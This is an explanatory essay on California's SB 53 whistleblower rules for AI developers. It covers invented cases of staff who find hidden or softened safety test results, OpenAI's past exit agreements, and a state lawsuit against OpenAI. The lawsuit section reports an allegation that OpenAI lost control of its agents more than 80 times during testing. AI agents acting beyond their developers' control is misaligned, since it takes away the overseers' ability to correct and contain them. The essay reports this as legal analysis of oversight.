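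SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misstating how well they follow their own frameworks. If the executives in the invented company knew about the thirteen answers and told the state or the public that the tests had found nothing of concern, they would very likely break the law.

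The outcome is less clear when a manager hides the answers from the executives. The law exempts a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances, so the company could argue that its executives sincerely believed the report they received. A court would then have to decide whether the manager's knowledge counts as the company's. If it doesn't, a company could benefit from its executives' ignorance, which is a further reason to send results to them directly.

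A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a missing document, a misleading statement, a missing incident report or a failure to follow its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The maximum was $10 million until the late changes. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and delaying a launch could easily cost more. The company pays the penalty, so the manager who hid the result pays nothing under this law.

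In February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it when the company released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it was in compliance, and that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Disputes like this are hard to settle because the company writes the rules it has to follow and can clarify them after a complaint.

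### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. On its first page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Its introduction does not accuse OpenAI of filing an incident report late or failing to file one, which is unsurprising because the state had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

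The complaint does make a closely related accusation, that OpenAI withheld information from state investigators. It alleges that the company refused to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

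If a court agrees, this would be suppression by the company itself, because a regulator with a subpoena is usually entitled to an answer. For now, this is one side's account. *California v. OpenAI*, a blog post by the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau, summarizes OpenAI's response, which is that the company has published technical reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it objects to being singled out. The summary doesn't include a reply about the subpoenas.

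The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. This is far below SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on how many violations the court counts. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and it doesn't need an AI law to pursue a company over false assurances.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo was among those who refused. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises.

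That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, but asked them not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

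SB 53 now prohibits any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, but it doesn't prohibit non-disparagement agreements in general. A company could still offer a departing researcher money not to criticize it to journalists, as long as the agreement left the researcher free to go to the Attorney General.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Employees can use it to report violations of the Preparedness Framework, and the company offers an anonymous hotline.

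In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from the same month, Anthropic promised protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report violations of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic had admitted that July to using such clauses in some severance agreements.

Google's general code of conduct applies to Google DeepMind's staff. It prohibits retaliation, provides a helpline, and covers all kinds of misconduct, from bribery to harassment. An evaluator worried about a test result would have to work out whether it violated the code, while Anthropic's promise was specific to its safety policy.

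Anthropic's promise not to silence public criticism goes further than SB 53, which doesn't protect employees who talk to the press. But a company can change its policy, and a former employee may have no practical way to enforce an old version. A promise in a published safety framework is stronger, at least in California, because a large developer must follow its framework and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

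### Reports about senior management

SB 53 requires a large developer to share the reports from its anonymous channel with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, but it must still share it with the others.

This only works if the employee knows whom to accuse. Suppose the evaluator reports that the thirteen answers have disappeared from the summary, but doesn't know that the head of research ordered their removal. Her report names nobody, so it goes to the head of research like the other reports. The directors also may not hear about the problem for a quarter, and the company could launch the model before then.

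In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised that reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to one or more board members. That would help against one powerful person, but only if directors are willing to confront management. The EU directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up on internal reports, and it also lets people report directly to the authorities.

A covered employee in California can also report to the Attorney General without using the company's channel first. That is probably the best choice when the accusation involves the chief executive or several senior people, because anyone inside the company who investigates it will ultimately work for them.

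### A contractor who sees a deleted result

This case and the next two are invented. A self-employed contractor who looks after the test servers notices someone has deleted the folder with the thirteen answers. In New York, the labor law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the deletion broke a law or hid a substantial and specific danger. The EU directive covers contractors, and the federal bill would too, but SB 53 doesn't protect her.

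The deletion may not have broken any rule. When a company redacts a document it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the redacted information for five years, but the law doesn't generally require companies to keep test results. The deletion might have violated the company's own framework, which the contractor may never have read.

In California, the contractor's best option may be to tell the evaluator, who is a covered employee and can make a protected report. The company could still end the contractor's work if it guessed who had noticed the deletion. This is a bad gap because companies often use contractors to maintain servers, and the people who do that work are well placed to see deletions.

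### A safety researcher told to soften a report

A manager asks a researcher to change "useful help on thirteen tasks" to "limited help on some tasks" in a report. SB 53 covers the researcher because her job is to assess risk. If the company uses the report in its public statements or its summary for the state, the change could make those misleading.

The timing is awkward because the company hasn't made a statement yet, but California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break the law. New York's law has a similar rule, and the EU directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen. She could decline to make the change and explain why in writing, which would also leave a record of what she was asked to do.

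The manager may have an honest reason, such as the biologist's view that four of the answers are harmless. The researcher keeps her protection even if the manager turns out to be right, as long as her belief was reasonable when she reported it. Giving both numbers in the report would be a sensible compromise. If the manager rejects that too, the researcher's suspicion becomes much more reasonable.

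### An engineer who copies files as proof

An engineer who normally works on the company's products sees both the original result and the softened report. He fears that someone will delete the original, so he copies the files to a personal drive. His legal position is much weaker than the researcher's. His job probably doesn't make him a covered employee, and SB 53 protects disclosing information but doesn't mention copying documents.

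A federal trade secrets law from 2016 protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't excuse other offenses, such as breaking into a system to get the files. Similarly, the EU directive protects people from liability for obtaining the information they report, unless the way they got it was itself a crime.

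Taking two versions of one report would be easy for him to defend, but taking an archive of training code would look like what Ding did. The transcripts are the best evidence but also the most dangerous files to keep on a personal drive.

The engineer may not need to copy anything. He could give the Attorney General the test's name, its date, the model version and, if the company keeps a tamper-evident log, the entry's fingerprint. Investigators could then demand that specific record. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas contained little that wasn't already public, which suggests how useful such details would be. A company would find it harder to answer vaguely when asked for one named file, though it could still destroy the file first. A lawyer could tell the engineer whether that risk justifies making a copy.

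### Trade secrets

Companies worry that protected reports will expose their secrets. The concern is reasonable, because safety findings can reveal training methods, and a government office may be easier to break into than an AI company. Employees can also misjudge what they need to disclose.

xAI has made a related argument in a lawsuit to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they train on. xAI considers the requirement an unconstitutional seizure of trade secrets and a form of forced speech, according to a legal commentary by Sokhansanj, who expects similar arguments against future transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without suing. The argument would probably be weaker against a requirement to report confidentially to a regulator, because such a report reveals nothing to competitors unless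 it leaks.

SB 53 reflects much of the companies' concern. It protects only reports made to the government or to people inside the company, and it exempts those reports from public records requests. Before passing a report on, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. But they can still send it to the Legislature, the Governor or federal agencies, and each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak.

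Supporters of official channels also argue that these channels reduce leaks to the press by giving employees another place to report concerns. This is plausible but unproven. California's channels had existed for almost eleven months when more than two dozen sources talked to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of these sources may have tried the official channels first, and others may not have qualified to use them.

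From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly report on the disclosures that covered employees have made. The report will contain only anonymized and combined information, so it may show how often people use the protected route without revealing what dangers they report.
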